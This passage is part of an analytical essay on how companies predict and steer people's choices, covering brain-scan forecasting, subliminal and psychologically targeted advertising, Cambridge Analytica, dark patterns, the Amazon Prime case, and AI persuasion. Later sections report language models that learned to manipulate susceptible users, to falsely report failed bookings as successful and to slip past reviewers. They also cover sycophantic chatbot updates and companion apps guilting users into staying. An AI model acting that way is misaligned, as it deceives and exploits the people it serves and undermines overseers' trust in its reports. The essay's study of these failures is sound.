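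Brain scans may improve market forecasts most when the people tested are unlike the target market. In a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, Brian Knutson of Stanford and his colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted market choices even when forecasts from the same people's behaviour did poorly, according to PsyPost. They attribute this to some early emotional reactions that different demographic groups share even if they go on to make different choices, Rotterdam School of Management reports. They were more cautious about representative samples, saying in a passage quoted by ScienceBlog that brain data "might still" improve the forecast.

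### From a predicted scan to a changed decision

All of these sales studies used real scans, which contain new information about how people reacted. By the estimate above, scanning 44 people, as in the grocery study, shows a group's response much more accurately than TRIBE v2 does. TRIBE v2 is also worst at predicting activity in the regions that forecast sales. The ventral striatum is subcortical, and TRIBE v2's scores in subcortical regions are a third to a half of its scores in the cortex.

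If predicted activity has a correlation of *r*₁ with real activity, real activity has a correlation of *r*₂ with sales, and the prediction carries no other information about sales, then:

correlation between predicted activity and sales = *r*₁ × *r*₂

With TRIBE v2's best group result of 0.4 and an invented *r*₂ of 0.5, this gives 0.2. If subcortical predictions are two to three times worse for groups as well, the result falls to between 0.07 and 0.1. A marketer who used a forecast this weak to choose the best of several adverts would get a fifth or less of the gain from a forecast with a correlation of 0.5. These figures are only illustrative, because the 0.4 measures how well the model's predictions track activity from moment to moment, and the model might be better or worse at ranking whole adverts.

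The model also predicts a slow, averaged signal, with one value per second, so it can't follow the rapid changes in brain activity as someone reads a word or notices a price. Models of electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage at the scalp, predict much faster changes. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves*, describes one that predicts the response to a picture or a phrase millisecond by millisecond. It learned from only 88 university volunteers looking at 360 photographs. EEG is also poor at showing where in the brain activity comes from. Most models of how the brain responds to images make another simplification by predicting a single fixed response to each image, although a real brain responds a little differently every time (*StimFlow*, 2026).

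Even a perfect prediction of brain activity would still have to be interpreted. Inferring a person's emotion from an active brain region is called reverse inference, and it often fails because most regions take part in many mental states. The amygdala, for instance, is often linked to fear, but the images that Chen and colleagues designed to activate it included smiling faces.

Suppose the platform in Diego's case finds a pattern of activity that appears in 80% of the moments when people feel ashamed and in 20% of other moments. If people feel ashamed 5% of the time, the probability that someone showing the pattern is ashamed is:

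(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The pattern appears in most moments of shame, but five out of six times it appears, the person isn't feeling shame. Sales forecasts avoid this problem because they only need brain activity to correlate with buying, whatever people were feeling. To find that correlation, however, a company needs data on what people bought.

It could then skip the brain model and predict sales directly from the features that TRIBE v2 takes as input. Predicted activity might still help if sales data are scarce, because training on brain scans could help a model identify the features people respond to. *NeuroViT* (2026) applies this idea to product images. It trained a vision model on fMRI data, checked the model's predictions against scans of people looking at pictures of hotels, and used the model to score images for marketers. One could test whether such scores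 are useful by forecasting sales from the ordinary features alone, then checking whether adding the predicted brain activity improves the forecast. Accurately predicting the scans doesn't guarantee that it will.

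## What advertising gained from psychology

Advertisers were trying to use psychology to increase sales long before they could use brain scans. Their record gives some idea of what happens when people with a strong commercial motive get a new way to predict or influence others.

### Vicary's popcorn

On 12 September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary called a press conference about an experiment in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. For six weeks, he said, the words "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" had flashed onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Each flash lasted three milliseconds, too short for anyone to read. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, Vicary claimed that this subliminal advertising had raised sales of soda by 18% and popcorn by 58%.

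The claim caused a panic. The editor of the Saturday Review accused such advertisers of breaking into "the deepest and most private parts of the human mind", and the CIA wrote a report on possible uses. Britain, Australia and the American broadcasters' association banned the technique without waiting for evidence that it worked. Other researchers could not repeat the result, and five years later Vicary admitted that the experiment had been "a gimmick". Far fewer people noticed the admission than the claim. In *Adcreep* (2017), the legal scholar Mark Bartholomew contrasts this rush to regulate with the lack of any rules on neuromarketing.

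People continued to believe in the technique after the confession. In the 1980s companies sold self-help tapes with hidden messages that supposedly improved memory or confidence. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues gave such tapes to 237 people for five weeks, after swapping the labels on half of them. The tapes improved neither memory nor confidence, but people who thought they had a confidence tape felt more confident. Evidently, customers can be satisfied with a technique for influencing people even if it doesn't work.

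*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 results from nine articles and found an average correlation of 0.06 between seeing a subliminal message and choosing the product. This correlation accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's choices, and Trappey concluded that there was very little effect. An effect of this size would still interest a company if it were real. When people otherwise split evenly between two products, about 53% of those who saw the message would choose the advertised one, compared with 47% of those who didn't. But most of the results came from laboratory samples of about 100 people or fewer, so the average is not very reliable.

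More recent experiments seemed to show a large effect under narrow conditions. In 2006 a Dutch team flashed the words "Lipton Ice" for 23 milliseconds during a computer task and then offered participants iced tea or mineral water. Among thirsty participants, more than 80% of those shown the words chose the iced tea, compared with 30% of those who weren't. Follow-up work suggested that the flashes affected only thirsty people who liked the brand but didn't drink it regularly. One of the experimenters argues in Scientific American that subliminal messages can work only if they come right before a decision and fit something the person already wants.

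Even this may overstate the effect. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* describes a first experiment with 230 people that gave some hints of an effect. A second, with 146 people whom the researchers had made as thirsty as they could, found none. With that many people, a true effect of 50 percentage points would have been very hard to miss.

### Adverts matched to Facebook likes

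Psychological targeting means choosing messages to fit a person's inferred personality or mental state. The evidence for it is much better, because researchers have tested it on real customers. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook.

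Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers had a database of many users' likes and personality test scores. For each page, they averaged the scores of the people who liked it, then picked the ten pages at each extreme. This let them choose an audience using one like per person, such as a like for the science fiction series *Stargate*, which pointed to introversion, or for "Making People Laugh", which pointed to extraversion.

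Matz and colleagues wrote some adverts for a British beauty retailer to appeal to extraverted women and others to appeal to introverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences. They did the same for a crossword app, using openness to new experiences instead of extraversion. The last campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was already mostly introverted. The researchers compared the company's usual slogan, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with one that began "Phew! Hard day?"

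| Product | People reached | Bought or installed, matched advert | Bought or installed, other advert | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 0.015% | 0.010% | 1.54 | 0.005 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 0.66% | 0.51% | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 0.37% | 0.32% | 1.15 | 0.05 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 50% more purchases" is true of the beauty campaign, where matching the adverts produced about five more purchases for every 100,000 women reached. The whole campaign led to 390 sales. The relative figure matters more to the retailer, since the matched adverts cost about £8 per sale and the mismatched ones almost £13.

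Critics of such studies object that people were not randomly assigned to adverts. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that advertising platforms show each advert to the users they expect to respond to it, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people within it. For instance, Facebook may have shown the extraverted advert to keener shoppers than those who saw the introverted one. The gap in sales would then partly reflect who saw each advert rather than what it said. The crossword campaign did reach groups of different sizes, from 8,926 people in the smallest of the four to 29,277 in the largest, but unequal groups do not prove that the results are biased.

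The beauty and crossword campaigns compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, as did some of the experiments with LLM-written messages. This can exaggerate the benefit of matching. Only the puzzle game campaign compared matched adverts with an ordinary one, and it had the smallest ratio. None of the campaigns had a group that saw no adverts, so nobody knows how many of the buyers would have bought anyway.

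An advertiser may not care whether the wording or the delivery produced the extra sales, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone using the study as evidence that knowing people's personalities gives power over them.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a brand of the British company SCL, sold personality-based ad targeting to American political campaigns. Some of its data came from a Facebook personality quiz made by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used the quiz, but the app could also collect data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan's company predicted personality traits from people's likes, and SCL eventually received data on about 30 million American voters.

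SCL's marketing material claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later examined 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) judged that the claim may have been an exaggeration. The letter partially lists what the company held in September 2015, and the largest datasets listed covered 160 million people. Some of the datasets have a stated number of data points per person. Someone who appeared in all of those would have had about 4,100 data points, only ten of them from the psychological profiles.

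SCL's methods were ordinary too. Its analysts mostly used free, popular software, tried many kinds of model and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO found no sign of proprietary technology, and thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to train the models. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about their leaders' public statements.

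The company used its scores to find groups of similar voters who could receive the same adverts. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not establish which data each campaign had used. It concluded that the data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because the data covered only American voters. The company's work for the Leave.EU campaign seems to have been limited to analysing membership data from UKIP, a political party.

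This account has gaps. Some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused interviews. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2020 that it had been unable to get the company's communications, which the British authorities had already seized. Elizabeth Denham, who led the ICO, told a UK parliamentary committee that the senators had never asked her office for them.

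The more serious gap is that the ICO investigated how the company handled data, not whether its adverts changed anyone's vote. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and SCL's director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years, but neither penalty shows whether the adverts persuaded anyone. Although the case is good evidence of a privacy scandal, it is very weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of psychological targeting.

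### Removing the adverts

Removing political adverts from some people's feeds at random is a better way to find out what the adverts do. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did this with Meta's help during the six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election, and reported the results in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Some of them saw no political adverts. For another group on Facebook, the experiment removed only the political adverts that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. Other adverts replaced the ones removed.

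Removing political adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of Donald Trump, even though the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 of them a week. One reason may be that campaigns were not mainly trying to change minds. Most presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters, and 46% of them asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade.

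An effect too small to detect can still be worth having. The results rule out an effect on turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points. (The article gives this limit as 0.0069 "percentage points", but its other calculations show that the figure is a proportion.) The estimate for votes is much less precise. Seeing all the adverts gained a party's presidential candidate about 2 net votes per 100 users (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 4.2). That is between 0 and 30 votes for every $1,000 spent, while an earlier study of television adverts implies about 6. Online adverts could therefore have been anywhere from worthless to five times as cost-effective as television. At the favourable end of the range, donations alone would have more than covered the cost of the adverts.

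Allcott and colleagues also list five earlier field experiments on online political adverts in the United States, Germany and Mexico. The estimates range from −0.4 to 23 votes per 1,000 viewings, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Small effects are hard to detect because the necessary sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of Δ in the share of people who do something, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

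*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / Δ²

Here *p* is the share of people who would act the same way anyway. If half of people would vote for a candidate anyway, detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points takes about 4 million people per group. If 1% would buy a product anyway, detecting the same change takes about 160,000 per group. Data on people's past behaviour can reduce these numbers. Few academics could run such an experiment, but a large platform has enough users to do it routinely.

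The campaigns that Matz and colleagues ran at least give an upper limit on how much the adverts increased purchases. If the beauty adverts caused all 390 recorded sales, they raised the share of women who bought something by 0.012 percentage points. Likewise, the adverts for the two apps raised installation rates by at most 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points.

### What a 0.1-point effect is worth

The people who sold these techniques and many of the people who feared them exaggerated their effects. Nothing in this record resembles mind control, but even a very small effect can be profitable for an advertiser if messages are cheap and the audience is large.

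Suppose a company shows one advert to ten million people and raises the share who buy by 0.1 percentage points, which is 10,000 extra customers. Allcott and colleagues put the average price of political adverts on Facebook and Instagram at $25.10 per thousand viewings. At that price the campaign costs $251,000, or about $25 per extra customer. In general:

profit = *N* × (*e* × *v* − *c*)

*N* is the number of people reached, *e* the effect, *v* the profit from each extra customer and *c* the cost of reaching one person. The company makes about $149,000 if *v* is $40, but loses $241,000 if *v* is $1, as for a snack.

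Now suppose the product is a loan that leaves the average borrower $1,000 worse off. The 10,000 extra borrowers lose $10 million in total, although 999 out of every 1,000 people who saw the advert would have behaved the same without it. An experiment with a few thousand participants would probably find no effect.

The same effect is less useful in an election. If the advert persuades 10,000 people who would not have voted to support the same candidate, it changes the result only if that candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer than 10,000 votes. If it persuades 10,000 people to switch sides, that margin rises to 20,000. A lender profits from every extra borrower, but a campaign gains little from extra votes that don't change the winner. Concern about psychological targeting has centred on elections, but on these numbers it is more dependable for selling things.

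### Where AI changes the calculation

AI makes adverts much cheaper to produce. A conventional photo shoot for a car advert can cost more than $50,000. *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained an image generator on the car adverts that consumers had rated most highly. Its adverts were rated 4.55 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.79 for real ones, although the best human-made advert beat the average AI one. These figures are ratings, not sales.

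In the example above, saving $50,000 would cut the campaign's total cost by only a sixth, because most of the money goes on reaching people. An advertiser who wants a different version for each of twenty kinds of customer would save far more, since twenty versions at $50,000 each would cost $1 million. AI therefore cuts costs most for tailored adverts, although LLM-written messages matched to personality have had mixed results.

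The calculation changes more when delivery is also nearly free, as it is for a chatbot talking to its own users or a platform sending notifications. An advert breaks even when its effect equals *c*/*v*, the cost of reaching one person divided by the value of a customer. At $25.10 per thousand viewings and $40 per customer, that is 0.063 percentage points. If reaching someone costs a hundredth of a cent, it is 0.00025 points, so almost any positive effect is profitable.

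The other big difference is that a chatbot, unlike an advert, can ask what is holding someone back and answer their objections. In some trials, AI conversations have changed opinions more than political adverts typically do, so advertising's record may be a poor guide to what a chatbot can achieve with someone willing to talk to it. But getting people to talk is harder than reaching them with an advert. In the beauty campaign, adverts reached 3.1 million women and got about 10,000 clicks.

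AI does not increase the amount of attention people have. If every advertiser can make a thousand versions of a message, they will still compete for the same space on the same screens, and may bid up its price. Rivals can also use the same tools, so much of the advantage should cancel out in a contest between two well-funded parties, such as presidential candidates. This protection is weakest where nobody is paid to argue the other side. For example, no one runs a campaign to talk people out of what they buy when they feel ashamed.

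## Dark patterns and optimisation by trial and error

Adverts try to influence people before they decide, but a company with its own website or app can also change how they decide, by moving a button, rewording a question or adding a step. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Some designers create dark patterns deliberately, using what psychologists know about attention and habit. A company can also produce one without using any psychology, by repeatedly testing new versions and keeping whichever performs best on its metrics.

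### How ordinary testing finds a trap

Suppose an online shop offers a paid membership at checkout, and its team runs a series of A/B tests on the offer. Each test compares the current page with a new version, such as one with a smaller link for declining, and the team keeps whichever gets more sign-ups.

If a platform uses testing to find twenty changes that each raise sign-ups by 3%, together they raise sign-ups by about 81% (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81). The platform doesn't need to know why any of them worked. Platforms can test much more than buttons this way; Facebook, for example, altered the emotional tone of some users' news feeds.

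The problem is that the count of sign-ups includes people who joined by mistake. With invented numbers for every 1,000 customers:

| Version | Joined on purpose | Joined by mistake | Total sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current page | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harder to decline | 38 | 20 | 58 |
| Clearly worded | 42 | 1 | 43 |

The clear page attracts the most willing members, but in the test it looks like a 14% loss. The team would therefore choose the page that is harder to decline, even though it puts off two willing customers.

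The company could correct for this by counting refunds, surveying people who cancel or checking how many members never use the service. If it only counts sign-ups, it may drift towards misleading designs without anyone intending to mislead. If it keeps a design after seeing evidence that many people are joining by mistake, it does so deliberately.

### How much dark patterns change decisions

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) measured the effect of dark patterns on large, representative samples of American consumers. The first of its two experiments offered people a data protection plan of doubtful value that would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. The control group could accept or decline with one click. The "mild" group first saw a recommended "accept" button and a button for other options, and people who wanted to decline had to say that they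 did not want to protect their data. The "aggressive" group also had to sit through several screens about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded final question.

| Group | Accepted the plan | Difference from control (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 14.5 |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 30.6 |

The American nudge units' trials had an average effect of 1.4 points, and even the mild design had about ten times that effect. The comparison is rough because the participants who saw the mild design were taking a survey rather than spending money on a real website, and may have paid less attention than they would when shopping.

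The aggressive design made many people angry, but the mild one did not, so a company that wants to keep its customers might do better with the mild version. People with less education were also significantly more susceptible to the mild version. A team that looks only at total sign-ups would not see this difference.

The second experiment tested tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to decline worked best. Emotionally loaded wording and claims that other people had signed up worked moderately well, while messages telling people to act immediately did not work. In both experiments, raising the price made little difference when the page used dark patterns.

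### Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes faster delivery and video streaming. In 2023 it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year and brought in $25 billion a year in subscription fees. That June, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how people joined and left Prime. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) gives only one side of the case, but much of it quotes Amazon's documents.

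According to the complaint, Amazon interrupted customers on their way to checkout with a page whose large orange button read, in 2018, "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a trial of Prime that became a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. To decline, customers had to find a less noticeable link with wording such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom.

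Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. Cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks, over four pages with fifteen options. Most of those options led customers out of the process without cancelling. Amazon named this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War, and measured its success by how many cancellations it prevented.

Amazon regularly tested new versions of the sign-up pages, and judged the Prime team by its number of subscribers. The FTC alleges that staff persuaded the company to try clearer designs four times between 2018 and 2021, that subscriptions fell each time and that executives had the changes undone each time. The complaint's detailed account is less uniform:

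- In 2018 the company tested clearer buttons and a more visible price on a small group of customers. It dropped the project because subscriptions fell.
- In 2019 an executive told the team to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups".
- In September 2020 Amazon introduced a "No thanks" button, a more visible price and clearer labels across the United States. By November it was clear that Prime would miss its financial goals, and in December executives decided to go back to the old design.
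- In March 2021 the FTC demanded information about Prime, and Amazon decided in May to make some changes. Even so, it did not substantially simplify cancellation in the United States until about April 2023.

Some Amazon staff had identified the measurement problem shown in the invented table. In a 2020 memorandum, they called the company's approach "short sighted" because its experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members and used the existing page as the baseline, so any clearer page was likely to look like a failure. According to another memorandum from that year, clarity would "right size" the membership to "intentional and genuine members", which put projects to improve clarity in conflict with those meant to increase membership.

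According to the FTC, Amazon had surveyed people who cancelled and had estimated how many subscribers did not know they had joined. Testing may have helped to produce the design, but by the FTC's account, executives chose to keep it after their staff had told them about the mistaken sign-ups.

The courts decided little of this. In September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken a law on online subscriptions by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms (Morton, 2025, *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*). He left most of the other claims for trial, including the claim that cancelling was not simple enough. Amazon settled two days after the opening arguments, and neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt (Axios, 2025, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*).

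The FTC reports that the settlement consists of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. The refunds average about $43 each, slightly less than the price of three months of Prime. The total settlement is about a tenth of one year's subscription fees. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as joining.

Critics disagree about which part of the case was weak. Daniel Castro of the technology policy think tank ITIF (2023) called the complaint "weak tea" and said its main argument was that cancelling took four more clicks than joining. The law firm Katten considered the cancellation evidence much stronger than the allegations of fraud at sign-up.

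The sign-up evidence is more useful for understanding how companies find such designs, because it comes from repeated tests. Clearer pages brought in fewer subscribers, but those lost may have included people who would have been happy to have Prime, as well as people who would have joined by mistake. The size of each fall would help to distinguish the two groups, but it is redacted in the public version of the complaint.

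### Training one network to steer people

In A/B testing, people usually think of the versions and every test needs real customers. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search and did most of it without people. Their method has four steps:

1. Record people's choices in a simple task.
2. Train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what has happened so far. As with Centaur, the training penalises the network for giving a low probability to the choice the person made.
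3. Train a second network, the adversary, to control the first. The adversary decides what happens next in the task and earns a point when the simulated person does what it is meant to make them do. It learns by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of steps, which would be impractical with real people.
4. Use the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the first network follows the choices of the person playing, and the adversary uses this information to decide its next move.

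The networks that imitated people were tiny, with at most ten units in their main layer. The adversary was given no information about known biases in human judgement.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face appeared when they won a cent. The adversary's goal was to get them to prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not make the target pay more often. People still chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

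Simulations show how the adversary could do this. It rewarded the target early on, until the simulated person settled on it. Then it assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so most of them went unseen. Some simulated people tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary learned to put that square's reward on the next turn, when they would probably miss it.

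In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and do nothing when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about the person playing. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had tended to make more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of about 23%.

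The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any amount of it with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. One adversary played the partner and aimed to earn as much as possible. It started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and paid back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid random amounts.

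Dezfouli and colleagues then trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and the gap between them shrank. The researchers used the same data and the same model of people for both, and changed only the goal:

selfish reward in each round = 3 × investment − repayment

fair reward after the last round = −|partner's total − person's total|

This may be the clearest case of dual use in research on human choice, because restricting the model to prevent the selfish version would also prevent the fair one.

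The tasks were very unlike everyday life, because participants had only cents at stake, no outside advice and no other source of rewards. A mobile game comes closer to these conditions than an election does, because the company that runs it controls when players win and records every choice they make. The method also worked slightly less well on people than in simulation, where the adversary in the first task got the target chosen 76.4% of the time.

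### Simulated juries and cognitive models

Choosing between two squares is much simpler than responding to an argument. To train a persuader for conversation, a developer needs simulated listeners who react to evidence in some of the ways that people do. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such listeners, built with equations from psychology and economics. In simulations that use transcripts of historical trials at London's Old Bailey, a prosecutor decides how to present the evidence, and a court updates its belief that the defendant is guilty.

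One of their equations, known as Grether's model, allows a listener to give too much or too little weight to new evidence and to earlier beliefs. For a choice between guilty and innocent, it is equivalent to:

new odds = (strength of the evidence)^*β* × (old odds)^*α*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. A rational listener has *α* = *β* = 1. Suppose each listener starts with a 20% belief in guilt, which is odds of 0.25, and hears evidence with a strength of 8. The rational listener's odds rise to 2, a belief of 67%. A listener who underreacts to evidence, with *β* = 0.5, reaches only 41%. One who neglects earlier beliefs, with *α* = 0.5, reaches 80%. A prosecutor might therefore need a different approach for each listener.

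Large LLMs could roughly follow such equations when the prompt described them, but small ones needed further training. Cheng and colleagues then trained small LLMs as persuaders. The average change of belief was 2.5 to 12% larger, in relative terms, for persuaders that had practised on several kinds of listener than for those that had practised only on rational ones. This held even when the listener was a different LLM, GPT-5-mini. Every listener in this comparison was a model, so whether the advantage would carry over to people is unknown.

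### When users' approval is the goal

A chatbot company already gets feedback from its users, so it may not need simulated listeners or equations. Many developers train their models partly on people's ratings, such as a thumbs-up after an answer. These ratings play the same role as the number of sign-ups in an A/B test and have the same flaw, because people sometimes approve of answers that harm them.

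Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained LLMs to get high ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. Some models learned to encourage users' harmful habits or report that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target those users while treating the others normally.

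This happens because training rewards even a small gain if nothing is lost elsewhere. Suppose that manipulation raises a susceptible user's average rating from 0.5 to 0.9 but would annoy everyone else. If a model can tell the two groups apart and manipulates only the 2% who are susceptible, its overall average rises by 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, and no one else's rating falls.

Such behaviour is also hard to find. If it appears in 2% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing none (0.98²⁰), and one who reads 100 still has a 13% chance. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem in Williams and colleagues' models. Adding safety training or filtering out bad examples helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

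These users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can produce rather than how often it happens in commercial products. A milder version has occurred in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. A/B tests had suggested that users liked the update, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was the wrong decision.

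### Chatbots that keep people talking

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 660 prompts that test whether chatbots use dark patterns. The six behaviours it covers include flattery, favouring the developer's own products, encouraging users to see the chatbot as a friend, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked only to rephrase or summarise it. Across 14 models, an average of 48% of responses contained the behaviour being tested, ranging from about 30% to 61% by model. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and flattery the least common, at 13%.

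Newer models have replaced those in the test, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The prompts were also designed to elicit the behaviour, which makes it look more common than it would be in ordinary use. Some of what the benchmark counts may be simple error. A distorted summary misleads the user but, unlike a design that brings in subscriptions, does not necessarily benefit anyone.

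The makers of companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have a clearer motive, because many of them earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. In around 40% of cases, the companion replied with a manipulative message. Some companions made users feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new photo, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

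The researchers then tried such messages on American adults in controlled conversations. The messages increased engagement after the goodbye, such as further replies, by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The most forceful messages also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that measured only the next few minutes would miss this reaction, as it would with the aggressive design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

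An investigator can't tell from a guilt-inducing reply alone what caused it. A designer may have instructed the LLM to discourage people from leaving, training on engagement may have favoured replies that kept people talking, or the LLM may have imitated clingy characters in fiction. The investigator would need the app's instructions, training goals and test results to find out, much as the FTC needed Amazon's internal documents.

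### What theory adds to trial and error

A company that has many users, a metric to maximise and control over the design can find ways to exploit people without reading any psychology. Keeping research on decision-making out of journals would not have stopped Amazon's tests, and it would not stop a chatbot from learning which answers people approve of. It would mostly hinder people who have no users to experiment on. Dezfouli and colleagues used published data for their first task, but they collected the data for the other two online, paying each participant a basic fee of 40 cents. Platforms have even less need for published data, because they already have records of their users' choices.

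The main argument against this conclusion is that theory makes the search much shorter. A sign-up page with ten elements and four options for each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible versions. If 5% of visitors sign up, detecting a change of 0.25 percentage points takes about 122,000 people per version, by the sample-size formula used earlier for adverts. Testing every version would take roughly 16 times the world's population. A designer who already knows that hidden information and trick questions work better than false urgency can start with a few promising versions.

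However, large companies can change one element at a time instead of testing every combination. In this example, that takes 30 tests and about 7 million visitors. A very large platform may get that many visitors in a few days, but a small shop might never get them. Theory therefore helps small operators most, though it also helps regulators. In its complaint, the FTC sorts Amazon's designs into "forced action", "interface interference" and "obstruction", categories from published research on dark patterns.

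Theory might also carry over to new settings better than a design chosen by testing on one page. Cheng and colleagues' persuaders are some evidence for this, since practising on listeners built from psychological equations helped them with a listener they had not practised on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the literature more directly in *HumanLLM*. They had an LLM summarise about 12,000 papers into descriptions of 244 traits and tendencies, such as overestimating how much other people notice us. The same LLM and a second one then wrote scenarios in which several of these interact, and the team trained two smaller models on conversations based on the scenarios.

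The smallest model's score for convincingly combining tendencies in a fictional character rose from 54.4% to 70.3%. But the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.1% without this training, so the advantage of a specially prepared collection of research may not last. Wang and colleagues had an LLM grade the characters against checklists. Their results show that models can act out what psychologists have described, but not that they can predict or influence real people.

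A wrong or oversimplified theory can also mislead the person using it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against a standard textbook rule for how people and animals learn from rewards. The network that imitated people chose the target 58% of the time when faced with this adversary, and 76% of the time when faced with one trained on human data. Measured from 50%, the first adversary had less than a third of the second's effect.

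How much theory matters therefore depends on how many attempts someone gets. A fraudster with one chance to deceive a company's finance director can't learn by trial and error, so has to rely on general knowledge of how people respond to authority and pressure. The owner of a subscription page, a mobile game or a popular chatbot can make millions of attempts and learn from each one.

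## What trials of AI persuasion and manipulation have found

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, and researchers have now tested this ability on tens of thousands of people. In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a model for about ten minutes and then rate it again. The models argue openly in some trials, while in others they may lie or hide whose interests they serve.

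### Nineteen models and 700 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science in 2025, is probably the largest public study so far. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran it with several universities. AISI describes three experiments in which more than 76,000 participants discussed over 700 political issues with 19 models.

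Conversations with AI models moved people's attitudes by about 10 points compared with a control group, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). The effect was 41 to 52% larger than that of a single written message, depending on the model.

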